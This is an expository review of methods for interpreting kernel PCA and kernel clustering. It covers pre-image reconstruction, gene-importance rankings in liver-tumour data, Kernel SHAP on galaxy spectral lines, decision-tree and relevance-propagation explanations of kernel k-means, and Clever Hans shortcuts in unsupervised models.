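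Mika and colleagues also computed approximate pre-images of the components. The first few looked almost identical to the components of ordinary PCA, apart from their signs, so the kernel makes the least difference to the components that are easiest to visualize.

Kwok and Tsang (2004), in *The Pre-Image Problem in Kernel Methods*, avoid iteration by using distances. If D is the distance between two images in feature space under a Gaussian kernel, then D² = 2 - 2exp(-γd²), where d is the distance between the inputs. Solving for d gives

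d² = -(1/γ) log(1 - D²/2).

They compute the distance in feature space from the target to its ten nearest training images, convert each distance with this formula, and find the point in pixel space that best fits all ten. They compare the training images to navigation satellites, whose distances from an object determine its position. Usually no input maps exactly to the target, so no point fits all the distances exactly.

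On noisy postal digits, Kwok and Tsang report clearer images and better signal-to-noise ratios with their method than with the iteration. But they ran kernel PCA separately for each digit, so a noisy 3 was compared only with other 3s, and they used the clean test images to choose the number of components. Both methods had these advantages, so the comparison is fair, but the results are weak evidence of how well either would restore a digit of unknown class.

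A third approach learns to find pre-images from examples. The pre-image of φ(x_i) is x_i itself, so the correct answer is known for every training image. Bakır, Weston and Schölkopf (2003), in *Learning to Find Pre-Images*, use kernel ridge regression to predict an image's pixels from its positions on the components. They trained on 100 clean postal digits and tested on 100 noisy ones. The learned map had a mean squared error of 29.2, compared with 31.6 for a direct search and 13.8 for ordinary PCA. Bakır and colleagues nevertheless judge that ordinary PCA failed, because its digits still looked poor. The errors reverse the ranking that Mika and colleagues found, perhaps because there were only 100 training images instead of 3,000.

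Some noisy images of one digit were restored as clean images of another. Bakır and colleagues reasonably point out that kernel PCA is not a classifier and that the noise made the task hard. They also warn that a learned map can fail for points far from the training data.

### A reconstruction without a search

N'konzi and Klus (2026), in *Solving the pre-image problem in kernel PCA*, derive a formula that needs neither a search nor a second model. As in the proof of the representer theorem, a function's value at x is its dot product with φ(x). Let π_d be the function that returns pixel d of an image. If π_d belongs to the feature space, its dot product with φ(x) is x_d, and its dot product with any other point in the space gives pixel d for that point. For a component v = Σ α_i φ(x_i), the result is Σ α_i x_{i,d}.

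The picture of a component is therefore the sum of the training images, each multiplied by its weight in the component. To reconstruct an image, N'konzi and Klus start from the average training image and add each component's picture, multiplied by the image's position on that component. With a linear kernel, this reconstruction is the same as in ordinary PCA. With all components, the method reproduces every training image exactly, but not necessarily new inputs. In the three-point example, the new point 1.5 is reconstructed as 1.25 with one component and as 1.73 with both.

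The derivation assumes either that the feature space contains the functions π_d or that the kernel is universal, which means that functions in its feature space can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded set of inputs as closely as desired. The Gaussian kernel is universal. Polynomial kernels meet the first condition only if they include a constant, as in (x·z + 1)³, although N'konzi and Klus leave out this restriction. Without the constant, the feature space of a cubic kernel contains only products of three pixel values, not single pixel values. The kernels that Schölkopf and colleagues used for their digits have no constant.

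N'konzi and Klus also prove a bound on how far their reconstruction can be from the best approximate pre-image. The bound depends on the lengths of the functions π_d in feature space. For a Gaussian kernel these functions normally lie outside the space and have no finite length, so the bound is no help for the most widely used kernel.

They also show, without any assumptions, that their map has the smallest squared error on the training images among all maps that add up fixed pictures in proportion to the component positions. But with the same number of components, it can never have a lower squared error on those images than ordinary PCA, whatever the kernel. All its reconstructions from 50 components, for example, lie on a flat, 50-dimensional sheet in pixel space, and ordinary PCA already finds the best such sheet for the training images.

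Their own test results fit this argument. The table shows mean squared errors, in thousandths, for 1,000 postal digits after training on 2,000. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, and both maps included a ridge term for noisy images.

| Method | 50 components, clean | 100 components, clean | 50 components, noisy | 100 components, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned map, Gaussian kernel | 3.1 | 0.66 | 41 | 45 |
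| New map, Gaussian kernel | 5.5 | 1.1 | 41 | 45 |
| New map, linear kernel | 5.3 | 0.59 | 42 | 45 |

On clean images, the learned map was clearly better than the new map with a Gaussian kernel. With 100 components, the linear kernel, which amounts to ordinary PCA, was best. With heavy noise, there was almost no difference. The Gaussian kernel in this test was also extremely wide. If the pixels were scaled as in the experiments of Mika and colleagues, two digits typically had a similarity of about 0.96, so the kernel was close to linear.

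The new map was also about 160 times faster than the learned map with 2,000 training and 2,000 test images. It worked with linear and cosine kernels, for which the learned map failed badly, although the learned map used the same kernel in both steps and might have worked with a different choice. In a test on two nested rings of points, with a much narrower Gaussian kernel and all components, the new map kept the rings apart, while the learned map moved points from one ring to the other. On MNIST, a larger collection of digits, N'konzi and Klus approximated the Gaussian kernel to save time. The new map had about a ninth of the learned map's error with the narrowest kernel, but about a third more error with the widest.

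The method works only for numerical data, since there is no obvious way to take a weighted sum of strings or graphs. Bakır and colleagues' approach can in principle be extended to strings by predicting one character at a time, and they tried this on artificial sequences.

### Reading a reconstructed digit

A reconstructed digit shows roughly what the retained components preserve. If an unusual hook on a 3 disappears, those components probably don't represent it, but the conversion back to pixels may also have removed it. Different conversion methods can return different images for the same target in feature space, and those differences don't come from kernel PCA.

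One check is to map the reconstruction z back into feature space and measure its distance from the target, which requires only kernel values. A large distance means the picture is a poor guide to the components, even if it looks like a digit. That resemblance is weak evidence because the methods here build their output from training digits. A reconstruction can therefore be plausible, in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, without being faithful. The digits reconstructed as the wrong class are the clearest example. Kwok and Tsang similarly warn that pictures of cluster centres can fall outside the range of the real data.

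A reconstruction also doesn't explain a classification, because its components are chosen for their large variance, and a classifier may rely on components with little variance. Mika and colleagues reconstructed digits using a Gaussian kernel, whereas the classifier with an error of 4.0% used products of five pixels, so their pictures don't show what that classifier relied on. Finding that out would require examining the contributions of its 3,000 training images or using a feature attribution for its score.

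## The genes behind kernel components in liver-tumour data

Reconstructing a sample is less helpful for gene data than for images of digits, because the result is a list of tens of thousands of measurements that nobody can take in at a glance. A ranking of the genes that most affect a sample's position on the components would be more useful. *Improvement of variables interpretability in kernel PCA* (Briscik, Dillies and Déjean, 2023) proposes a method for computing such a ranking, called KPCA-IG, and applies it to 257 liver tissue samples.

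### Why kernel components have no loadings

In ordinary PCA, a variable's loading is its weight in a component. It is the change in a sample's position along that component when the variable rises by one unit, and it is the same for every sample.

A kernel component has weights for training examples instead of variables. A variable affects the component only through the sample's similarities to those examples, so the effect of changing it depends on where the sample is. This happens even with a single variable. In the three-point example, the slope of the first kernel component is 0.17 at the point 0, -0.48 at 1 and -0.10 at 3. Increasing the variable slightly therefore raises the component's value at the first point and lowers it at the other two, whereas an ordinary component would have the same slope everywhere.

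The liver data have far more genes than samples, so Groenen and Greenacre's formula could give each gene a coefficient so that together they reproduce a kernel component on the 257 samples. But with so many genes, we would learn little about the component from such a match.

### From slopes to a ranking

KPCA-IG starts from the slopes, which for a Gaussian kernel have the same form as the gradient of a classifier's output. The slope of component c with respect to variable d at training point x_j is

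s_jcd = -2γ Σ_i α_ic k(x_i, x_j)(x_{j,d} - x_{i,d}),

where α_ic is the weight of example i in component c. Reverter, Vegas and Oller (2014), in *Kernel-PCA data integration with enhanced interpretability*, had already used such slopes to draw arrows on a plot of the components. Each arrow shows which way a sample would move if a chosen variable increased, but the user has to know which variable to draw.

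Briscik and colleagues turn the slopes into a score for every variable. At each training point they take the length of the variable's slopes over the q retained components, and then average over the n points:

r_d = (1/n) Σ_j √(Σ_c s_jcd²).

In the three-point example with one component, the score is the average of 0.17, 0.48 and 0.10, which is 0.25. The method uses no random sampling and works with any differentiable kernel. With a linear kernel, the slopes are the loadings, so KPCA-IG extends a familiar measure. Briscik, Heimida and Déjean (2025) have since released it as *kpcaIG*, a package for the statistics language R.

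With a Gaussian kernel, raising any variable moves φ(x) through feature space at the same speed, √(2γ), wherever x is. Variables therefore differ only in how much of that movement lies along the retained components. Keeping every direction of the feature space would give all the variables the same score, so the ranking depends heavily on which components the analyst keeps.

### Benchmarks with known groups

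Briscik and colleagues first tested the method on three sets of gene measurements from patients in known groups. Glioma has 50 patients and 4,434 genes, Carcinom has 174 patients and 9,182 genes, and GPL93, from a study of prostate tumours, has 165 patients and 12,626 genes. They kept only the top-ranked genes, clustered the patients with the standard k-means algorithm, and compared the clusters with the known groups.

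The table shows normalised mutual information, which is 0 if the clusters are unrelated to the groups and 1 if they match exactly. The Laplacian score is a simple measure that favours genes with similar values in neighbouring samples. NDFS is designed for clustering and must be given the number of groups. The permutation method also ranks genes by their effect on kernel components.

| Dataset | Genes kept | Laplacian score | NDFS | Permutation | KPCA-IG |
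|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glioma | 10 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Glioma | 150 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Glioma | 300 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Carcinom | 10 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Carcinom | 150 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Carcinom | 300 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| GPL93 | 10 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| GPL93 | 150 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| GPL93 | 300 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

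On Glioma, the Laplacian score did better than KPCA-IG at all three sizes. By a second measure, clustering accuracy, KPCA-IG led with 300 genes (0.57 against 0.52 to 0.55), but the differences are within the variation between runs. With ten genes, KPCA-IG's accuracy was 0.42, below the other methods' average of 0.45, although the abstract says it was equal to or greater than their average.

KPCA-IG's clearest advantage is speed. On GPL93, it took 39.8 seconds, while the permutation method took 17,691 seconds, or nearly five hours. The Laplacian score took 2.1 seconds but found almost nothing on this dataset.

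These benchmarks don't directly test whether the ranking accurately describes the components. Kernel PCA finds the directions of greatest variance, and the largest differences between patients may have nothing to do with their diagnosis. So a ranking could describe the components perfectly and still recover the groups poorly.

### The liver samples

The liver data contain 152 tumours, 91 samples of non-tumorous tissue from patients with liver cancer, and 14 samples of normal liver. Each sample has 54,613 measurements of gene activity. Briscik and colleagues standardised the measurements and used a Gaussian kernel with γ = 0.00001. The kernel is less wide than such a small γ would usually make it, because with so many standardised variables the average squared distance between two samples is about 109,000. Samples that far apart have a similarity of 0.34. The team chose this γ partly because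 it gave a clear two-dimensional picture, in which the tumours largely separate from the other tissue.

Ranking all the measurements by their effect on the first two components took 11 minutes. The top five were ARPC5, TTC36, LINC01093, OIT3 and CDK1. The arrows showed TTC36 as more active in the non-tumorous tissue, which fits earlier evidence that its protein may suppress liver tumours. CDK1 was more active in the tumours, and studies of several cancers link high CDK1 levels to worse outcomes.

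Four of the top 25 genes showed no difference between the groups: ARPC5 (ranked first), IPO11, SCOC and C3orf38. Briscik and colleagues suggest that these genes may account for other variation or interact nonlinearly with genes that do differ. This is possible because a gene can score highly if it affects the positions of samples within a group. But technical differences between batches of samples could have the same effect, and the ranking is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

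The exact order of the leading genes probably means little, because the 25th score is only 4% below the first, while the reported standard deviations are around 30% of the scores. The ranking does distinguish the top of the list from the bottom, where scores are about an eighth as large. ADAM10 appears twice, in 10th and 13th place, because the data contain more than one measurement of it.

No one knows which genes a correct ranking should put first, so Briscik and colleagues searched the medical literature for the genes that their method had selected. Most had links to cancer. This is weak evidence for the ranking, because there is so much research on genes and cancer that a search would probably find links for many genes on any list. Some of the links are also to cancers outside the liver. For PRC1, for example, they cite studies of cervical, kidney and adrenal tumours. CDK1 and CCNB1 help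 to drive cell division, so finding them in a comparison of tumours with other tissue is not surprising. The evidence would have been much stronger if they had also searched for randomly chosen genes in the same way, without knowing which genes the method had selected.

Briscik and colleagues also repeated kernel PCA using only the top-ranked genes, at thousands of cut-offs, and measured how clearly the samples formed two clusters. The clusters were consistently clearer than with randomly ordered genes. But random order is an easy baseline to beat, and they didn't compare the ranking with one based on ordinary PCA loadings, which would have shown whether the kernel found genes that a linear method misses.

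Even a correct ranking wouldn't show whether a gene is more active in tumours, because the scores have no sign. Averaging over samples can also hide a gene that matters only in a small group. A gene with a slope of 1 in the 14 normal livers and 0 everywhere else would score 0.054 and rank below a gene with a slope of 0.06 in every sample. Like other feature attributions, the ranking also doesn't show which genes interact.

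### Shuffling one variable

The permutation method makes large changes to a variable instead of infinitely small ones. It shuffles the variable's values among the samples, recomputes the kernel components and measures how far they are from the originals. The R function *kernel.pca.permute* does this using the Crone-Crosby distance between the two sets of components. Briscik and colleagues credit the approach to Mariette and Villa-Vialaneix.

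Shuffling uses only values that occur in the data and measures an actual change in the components, so it can detect a variable whose slope is small at most samples but which matters over its full range. But the result depends partly on chance, and the method has to compute a new kernel matrix for each variable. If the difference in speed on GPL93 also held for the liver data, the permutation method would take more than three days.

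Shuffling can also break the relationships between genes. If 50 genes rise and fall together, shuffling one of them creates samples that probably don't exist in nature. It also barely changes the kernel, because the other 49 still carry the same information. Each gene then looks unimportant even if the group matters a great deal. KPCA-IG has a similar problem because it also changes one gene while holding the others fixed.

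### Polynomials that imitate the components

Spofe, the method in *Interpretable Feature Interaction via Statistical Self-supervised Learning on Tabular Data* (Zhang and Xiong, 2025), finds interactions between variables by approximating kernel components with short polynomials. It builds every term up to degree two: a constant, each variable, its square, and the product of each pair. It compares each term with a "knockoff", an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other terms but no information of its own about the component. A term scores well if it helps predict the component more than its knockoff does. Spofe adds up each term's scores across the components, giving more weight to components with more variance.

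In simulated particle collisions from a search for the Higgs boson, Spofe selected 16 of the 325 terms formed from 24 variables. Eleven were products of a variable and the combined mass of a lepton and a neutrino. Zhang and Xiong consider this physically meaningful because the mass helps to identify a step in the boson's decay. But if the mass varies little around a large average, multiplying a variable by it mostly rescales the variable. Four of the five single variables selected also appear multiplied by the mass, so some of the apparent interactions may not be real.

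The p-values for these terms are also misleading. The best term has a p-value of 0.003, the second 0.006 and the third 0.009, because each is the term's rank divided by the number of terms. A cut-off of 0.05 therefore selects about 5% of the terms in any dataset, even one of pure noise. Zhang and Xiong prove a limit on the expected share of false selections, but only for one component at a time, and they acknowledge that it doesn't cover the combined scores.

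A polynomial is still easier to check than a ranking, because anyone can measure how closely it reproduces the component. Zhang and Xiong compared the two by eye for the Higgs data and found a close match. They reduced each dataset to between 20 and 25 variables before building the polynomials. A polynomial for the full liver data would have about 1.5 billion terms, so an analyst would first have to discard nearly all the genes, perhaps including some that matter only in combination.

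### Kernel SHAP and the galaxy NGC 1068

Takeuchi, Akaho and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Multi-Line Analysis Combined Kernel PCA and Kernel SHAP*, explain each point separately instead of averaging. They divided a map of the nearby galaxy NGC 1068 into 683 cells and described each cell by the strengths of 13 spectral lines, which are radio emissions that reveal particular molecules. They ran kernel PCA with a Gaussian kernel, then used Kernel SHAP to calculate how much each line contributed to each cell's position on a component.

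Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values by switching variables off. For one cell, it picks a random subset of lines, keeps their values and replaces the rest with background values, here taken from the centre of a cluster of cells. It runs this artificial cell through the kernel PCA model, without refitting, and records the position. After repeating this for about 2,000 subsets, it fits a linear formula that uses which lines were kept to predict the position. The coefficients are the estimated Shapley values.

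The "kernel" in the name is the weight that each subset has in this fit. For D variables, a subset of s of them has the weight

(D - 1) / (C(D, s) · s · (D - s)),

where C(D, s) is the number of subsets of that size. With 13 lines, a subset of one has 462 times the weight of a subset of six. This weighting has nothing to do with the Gaussian kernel. It doesn't measure the similarity of two items, and it would be the same if the model were a neural network.

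For the first two components, the Shapley values agreed well with the loadings from ordinary PCA in both sign and relative size. This agreement was to be expected, because Takeuchi and colleagues had chosen γ so that the first two kernel components would reproduce the maps from ordinary PCA, though they take it as a sign that the method works. With their γ of 0.001, two cells separated by the average squared distance have a similarity of 0.97, which makes the kernel almost linear except for cells with extreme values.

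The third component is strongly positive at the galaxy's active nucleus and weakly positive in the spiral arms. The largest positive contributions come from HC₃N and N₂H⁺ at the nucleus, and mainly from forms of carbon monoxide in the arms. Separate explanations are useful here because an average over all the cells would have mixed the two.

Negative values on the third component follow the direction of gas flowing out of the nucleus. To check this, Takeuchi and colleagues estimated how much of each molecule the outflow cells contain. The estimates for six molecules correlated with the component at below -0.7, but they were calculated from the same spectral lines, and the paper lists results for only eight cells. Takeuchi and colleagues conclude that the first four components have a physical meaning, whereas earlier work with ordinary PCA found one only for the first two. They didn't test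 whether the later components might partly be curved functions of the earlier ones, like the horseshoes in the voting data.

Kernel SHAP would be hard to use on the liver data. Under the software's default rule, which Takeuchi and colleagues used, 54,613 variables would require about 111,000 subsets per sample, or 29 million evaluations for all 257 samples. Exact Shapley values would avoid both the sampling and the choice of background values, and a Gaussian kernel component has the form that Mohammadi and colleagues need to calculate them. But their calculation grows with the square of the number of variables, so it suits the 13 spectral lines much better than the full set of genes.

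## Why a point belongs to a cluster found with a kernel

Kernel PCA gives every item a position on a continuous scale. Analysts who want groups, such as types of tumour, use clustering, which finds them without using labels. In the standard method, k-means, the analyst chooses the number of clusters, k. The algorithm starts with a guess at the clusters, computes the centre of each one (the average of its members), moves every item to the cluster with the nearest centre, and repeats the last two steps until no item changes cluster.

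Kernel k-means, like ordinary k-means, assigns each item to the cluster with the nearest centre, but it measures distance in feature space. The centre is an average of mapped items and usually has no pre-image, so nobody can look at it.

### Similarity and compactness

Kernel values are enough to find the distance to such a centre. If m is the average of φ(y) over the members y of a cluster C, multiplying out the squared distance gives

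‖φ(x) - m‖² = k(x, x) - (2/|C|) Σ k(x, y) + (1/|C|²) Σ k(y, z),

where |C| is the number of members, the first sum runs over the members and the second over all pairs of them. The term k(x, x) is the same for every cluster. Membership therefore depends on x's average similarity to the members and on the members' average similarity to one another, which measures how compact the cluster is.

With a Gaussian kernel and γ = 0.5, a new point at 2 has an average similarity of 0.371 to the cluster {0, 1} and 0.073 to the cluster {4, 5}. Both clusters have a compactness of 0.803. The squared distances are 1 - 0.742 + 0.803 = 1.06 to {0, 1} and 1 - 0.146 + 0.803 = 1.66 to {4, 5}, so the point joins {0, 1}.

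The difference of 0.60 between these distances is the sum of contributions from the cluster members: +0.135 from the point at 0, +0.607 from 1, -0.135 from 4 and -0.011 from 5. The contributions from 0 and 4 cancel, so the new point joins the first cluster almost entirely because of the point at 1. Hofmann and colleagues introduce kernel classification with the same comparison of distances, using labelled classes instead of clusters.

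When clusters differ in compactness, a new point can join the cluster that is farther away in the input space. If the looser cluster {4, 7}, whose compactness is 0.506, replaces {4, 5}, a new point at -3 has almost no similarity to either cluster. Its squared distances in feature space are 1.79 to the centre of {0, 1} and 1.51 to the centre of {4, 7}, so it joins {4, 7}, although {0, 1} lies between them. This happens because a looser cluster has a shorter centre vector in feature space, which makes it closer to points that resemble neither cluster. An explanation that listed only similar members would miss this reason.

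### Two rings

If four points are spaced evenly on a ring of radius 1 and twelve on a ring of radius 3 around the same centre, ordinary k-means can't separate the rings. Both rings have the same average, and k-means with two different cluster centres always divides the plane by a straight line.

With γ = 0.5, the two rings have different centres in feature space. Each inner point is at a squared distance of 0.53 from its own ring's centre and 1.07 from the other. Each outer point is at a squared distance of 0.86 from its own ring's centre and at least 1.39 from the other. No point changes cluster, so kernel k-means keeps the rings apart once it has found them.

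However, a point can be less similar to some members of its own ring than to a member of the other ring. Two points on opposite sides of the outer ring have a similarity of almost zero, while an outer point can have a similarity of 0.135 to an inner one. About 99% of an outer point's average similarity to its own ring comes from itself and its two neighbours.

### The link to spectral clustering and kernel PCA

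The cost that kernel k-means tries to minimise is the total squared distance of all items from their centres. It equals

Σ k(x, x) - Σ_C (1/|C|) Σ k(y, z),

where the last sum runs over pairs within cluster C. Only the second part depends on the clusters. For each cluster, let u be a list with the entry 1/√|C| for members and 0 for everyone else. The second part is then the sum of uᵀKu over the clusters, and the lists are orthogonal and of length 1. If we allow any orthogonal lists of length 1, the best choice is the top k eigenvectors of the kernel matrix K. Spectral clustering computes eigenvectors of this kind and then turns them into groups. Apart from centring and scaling, they are also the weights of the leading components in kernel PCA.

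Dhillon, Guan and Kulis (2004), in *Kernel k-means, Spectral Clustering and Normalized Cuts*, proved that kernel k-means with suitable item weights and a rescaled kernel has the same objective as the normalised cut, a popular goal in spectral clustering. This objective is to minimise the share of each cluster's total similarity that goes to items outside the cluster. Dhillon, Guan and Kulis (2005), in *A Unified View of Kernel k-means, Spectral Clustering and Graph Cuts*, extended the result to other ways of cutting a graph.

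The eigenvectors give kernel k-means, which can get stuck in a local optimum, a good starting point. They are not clusters themselves, and, as with kernel PCA, they can split a uniform group. Dhillon and colleagues clustered 3,498 handwritten digits ten times from random starts and ten times from spectral starts, which use the eigenvectors. The average normalised mutual information with the true digits was 0.666 for random starts and 0.698 for spectral starts. An item's cluster, and so the explanation for it, can depend on where the algorithm started.

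### A small tree in place of the clusters

Fleissner, Vankadara and Ghoshdastidar (2024), in *Explaining Kernel Clustering via Decision Trees*, replace kernel clusters with a decision tree that tests, one variable at a time, whether the variable lies in an interval. Each of the tree's k leaves is a cluster.

Iterative Mistake Minimization (IMM) builds such trees for ordinary k-means, but it requires the coordinates of the centres. With a Gaussian kernel, some coordinates in feature space must depend on more than one input variable. If each depended on only one, the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) would satisfy k₁₃ = k₁₂ + k₂₃ - 1, where kᵢⱼ is the kernel value for points i and j. The Gaussian kernel gives k₁₃ = k₁₂k₂₃, and both equations hold only if γ = 0.

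Fleissner and colleagues therefore use substitute features. Their method, Kernel IMM, has four steps:

1. Run kernel k-means to get the clusters that the tree should imitate.
2. For each variable z separately, compute features proportional to zʲ exp(-γz²) for j = 0, 1, 2 and so on, often only up to 5. These come from the power series of a one-variable Gaussian kernel.
3. Compute the cluster centres in these features and run IMM. At each branch it picks the cut that separates the fewest items from their own centre, and it stops when every leaf contains one centre.
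4. Translate each cut into an interval. For positive z, each feature has at most one peak, so the values above a threshold form a single interval.

They measure the loss in quality by the price of explainability, which is the tree's cost divided by the lowest possible cost of kernel k-means. They prove that the price is at most of order dk² for d variables, compared with k² when IMM imitates ordinary k-means. The extra factor d comes from treating the variables separately. The bound on the price holds only if the clusters the tree imitates are close to the best, because the proof compares the tree with those clusters. The bound is also loose. For breast-cancer data with 30 variables and two clusters, dk² is 120, and the bound multiplies this by an unspecified constant.

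In practice, the prices were far lower. The table compares Kernel IMM with CART, a standard decision-tree algorithm trained on the cluster labels.

| Dataset | Clusters | Kernel IMM | CART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathbased (artificial) | 3 | 1.066 | 1.070 |
| Aggregation (artificial) | 7 | 1.001 | 1.001 |
| Flame (artificial) | 2 | 1.023 | 1.027 |
| Iris flowers | 3 | 1.005 | 1.005 |
| Breast cancer | 2 | 1.002 | 0.993 |

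CART did about as well, although it has no guarantee. On the cancer data, its price of explainability is below 1 because kernel k-means had not found the best clusters.

A price close to 1 is weak evidence that a tree matches the clusters. In the example with two rings, the correct clusters have a cost of 12.51. Cutting both rings in half is useless, but it gives a cost of 12.69, so its price would be only 1.015. With a narrow Gaussian kernel, most items are far from every centre, so even a bad clustering has only a slightly higher cost than a good one. Fleissner and colleagues acknowledge the problem and also report agreement with the true groups, but this doesn't measure how well the tree matches the kernel clusters either. On the cancer data, the tree agreed with the true groups slightly better than kernel k-means did, which is possible only if the tree and kernel k-means clustered some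 items differently.

Adding leaves to the tree can help. If the two rings were unbroken, no single interval would separate them, but two interval tests, one on each coordinate, would, because only inner points have both coordinates between -1 and 1. Fleissner and colleagues propose two ways to add leaves, and the larger trees mostly matched the true groups as well as kernel k-means did. They note that each extra leaf makes a tree harder to interpret.

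For some kernels the price can be infinite. Their example uses the squared dot product and the points (0, 1), (0, -1), (1, 0) and (-1, 0). This kernel maps opposite points to the same place, so pairing them has zero cost. They argue that no tree with two leaves can produce this pairing, but one of their own interval tests does, by checking whether the first coordinate lies between -½ and ½. Rotating the points by 45 degrees fixes the argument, because any single test that splits them then groups neighbours instead of opposite points.

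### Passing the evidence back to the variables

The other approach leaves the clusters unchanged and divides the evidence that a point belongs to a cluster among the variables. In *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019) rewrite kernel k-means with a Gaussian kernel as a four-layer network, much as Bley and colleagues later did for support vector machines. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) notes that such rewriting needs no retraining.

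The first three layers work as in Bley and colleagues' network, except that members of the item's own cluster replace the positive support vectors and members of a competing cluster replace the negative ones. The fourth layer takes a soft minimum over the competing clusters. The output is the logarithm of the odds that the item belongs to its cluster. Layer-wise relevance propagation then passes this number back to the variables, mostly through the nearest competing cluster and the cluster members closest to the item.

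The network exactly reproduces a version of kernel k-means in which every centre has length 1, which removes the advantage of loose clusters. In the earlier example, the point at -3 would join {0, 1} instead of {4, 7}, so the network's explanation could be for a different assignment from the one ordinary kernel k-means makes.

Kauffmann and colleagues first tested the method on MNIST digits, with the clusters fixed to the ten true classes. For a 3, the important pixels formed two empty areas on the left, which would turn the digit into an 8 if filled in. They then replaced pixels in order of relevance and measured how fast the evidence fell. It fell faster than with explanations based on the gradient at the image, but more slowly than with two methods that first search for a reference image on the cluster's boundary. Those two methods took much longer to compute, and they had an advantage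 because the test took its replacement pixels from the same reference image.

A second experiment clustered real messages, posted to 20 mailing lists around 1996. Kauffmann and colleagues represented each message by the average of its word vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for related words. On test messages, the clusters had a purity of only 45%, so many mixed messages from different lists. The explanations suggested that two messages from different lists shared a cluster because of words such as "evidence", "court" and "warrant". A post about motorcycles and an advertisement for a bike rack seemed to share another because of brand names and the words "bike" and "car".

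Kauffmann and colleagues take this as support for the clusters, and a low purity score alone is a poor reason to reject them. But they show only four messages, and word vectors already place related words together, so a sensible-looking list of words is not surprising. The algorithm also started from the true mailing lists and moved away from them, so other groupings fit better by its own measure.

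### Explaining outliers

The method grew out of earlier work on one-class support vector machines, which learn what normal items look like and flag the rest. Their score is a weighted sum of similarities to support vectors, high for normal items and low for outliers. Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon (2018), in *Towards Explaining Anomalies*, argue that normal items and outliers need different explanations. A normal item at the peak of a Gaussian bump can't be explained by a direction, so they list the support vectors it resembles. An outlier is far from all the support vectors, so they explain it by how far away it is and in which direction.

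For outliers, the explanation uses the negative logarithm of the score, which acts like a soft minimum of the squared distances to the support vectors. Each support vector's share of this value is then divided among the variables in proportion to the squared difference between the item and the support vector on each variable.

To test this, the researchers trained the machine on images with a particular digit on the left and nothing on the right. When they changed both halves, the explanation assigned relevance to both. A simpler model, which estimated a separate variance for each pixel, largely ignored the left half. In another test, the method found a circle that the researchers had hidden in a picture of a grid, where people couldn't see it. The method also reacted to small artefacts from resizing images, so the researchers smoothed the images to avoid them.

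### Right for the wrong reason

A model can group or flag items correctly while relying on something irrelevant. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. As *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* recounts, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to unintentional cues from its handler.

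In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for the Clever Hans effect in models trained without task labels. One was PubMedCLIP, a network trained to match medical images with their captions. The similarity of two images is the dot product of their features in the network, which makes it a kernel. Kauffmann and colleagues used the method of Eberle and colleagues to divide this similarity among pairs of image regions. Two chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients counted as similar mainly because both had text printed on them.

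They then trained a classifier on these features to detect COVID-19, using healthy and other negative X-rays from a large American collection and both positive and negative ones from GitHub. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. But it wrongly flagged 10 of the 25 negative test images from GitHub (40%) and none of those from the American collection.

They also tested general image networks on photographs. CLIP, which PubMedCLIP is based on, learned from images and their captions, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins learned to match altered crops of the same image. The table gives the percent accuracy of simple classifiers trained on these networks' features, and of a network trained with labels.

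| Network | Trucks | Trucks with an added logo | Fish | Fish with people in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The explanations had pointed to these weaknesses. They showed that CLIP matched garbage trucks by a logo in the corner of the picture, and that all three networks trained without labels matched fish by the people in the photographs. When Kauffmann and colleagues removed the parts of CLIP that responded most to text, its accuracy on trucks with a logo returned to 85.0%.

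The case closest to kernel clustering is a detector of manufacturing defects. It scores an image by a soft minimum of its squared pixel distances to defect-free images. This score equals the negative logarithm of the image's average Gaussian similarity to them, divided by γ. On five kinds of product, the detector's average F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, was 0.92. The explanations showed that the detector's scores depended partly on fine-grained noise in the background. Kauffmann and colleagues then switched to a better resizing method that smooths out this noise. F1 fell to 0.80, and the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%, because the smoother images were closer to the training images and more of the defective ones scored below the alarm threshold. Blurring all images first, including the training images, brought F1 to 0.93 with the new resizing. The five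 products were the ones, out of 15, on which the detector had worked well, so the study shows how a good F1 score can mislead but does not measure how often this happens.

PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector that uses neural network features, also dropped, from 0.92 to 0.85. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), every detector relied on irrelevant features in at least some cases, but they did so in different ways, and combining them reduced the problem. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* reports a similar problem with watermarks.

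Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these failures more to the learning method than to the data. This is convincing for the defect detector, because a Gaussian kernel on pixels gives every pixel the same importance, and the model cannot learn to ignore the background without labels. The distinction is less clear for CLIP, since text in an image often does help to match it to a caption.

### Different kernels, different clusters

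Choosing a kernel means deciding what counts as similar. For the four points (±1, ±1), the squared dot product pairs opposite corners, while a Gaussian kernel pairs neighbouring ones. Either can be appropriate, depending on the purpose. Dhillon and colleagues wanted genes with opposite patterns of activity in the same cluster, because such genes may have related functions. The squared dot product grouped them this way in data on 517 human and 5,246 yeast genes.

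The kernel's width also affects which cluster a point joins. With γ = 0.01 instead of 0.5, the point at -3 joins {0, 1}, because kernel k-means with a very wide Gaussian kernel behaves like ordinary k-means. Fleissner and colleagues chose the kernel and γ whose clusters best matched the true groups, which analysts normally don't know. Kauffmann and colleagues set γ by one rule for digits and another for messages.

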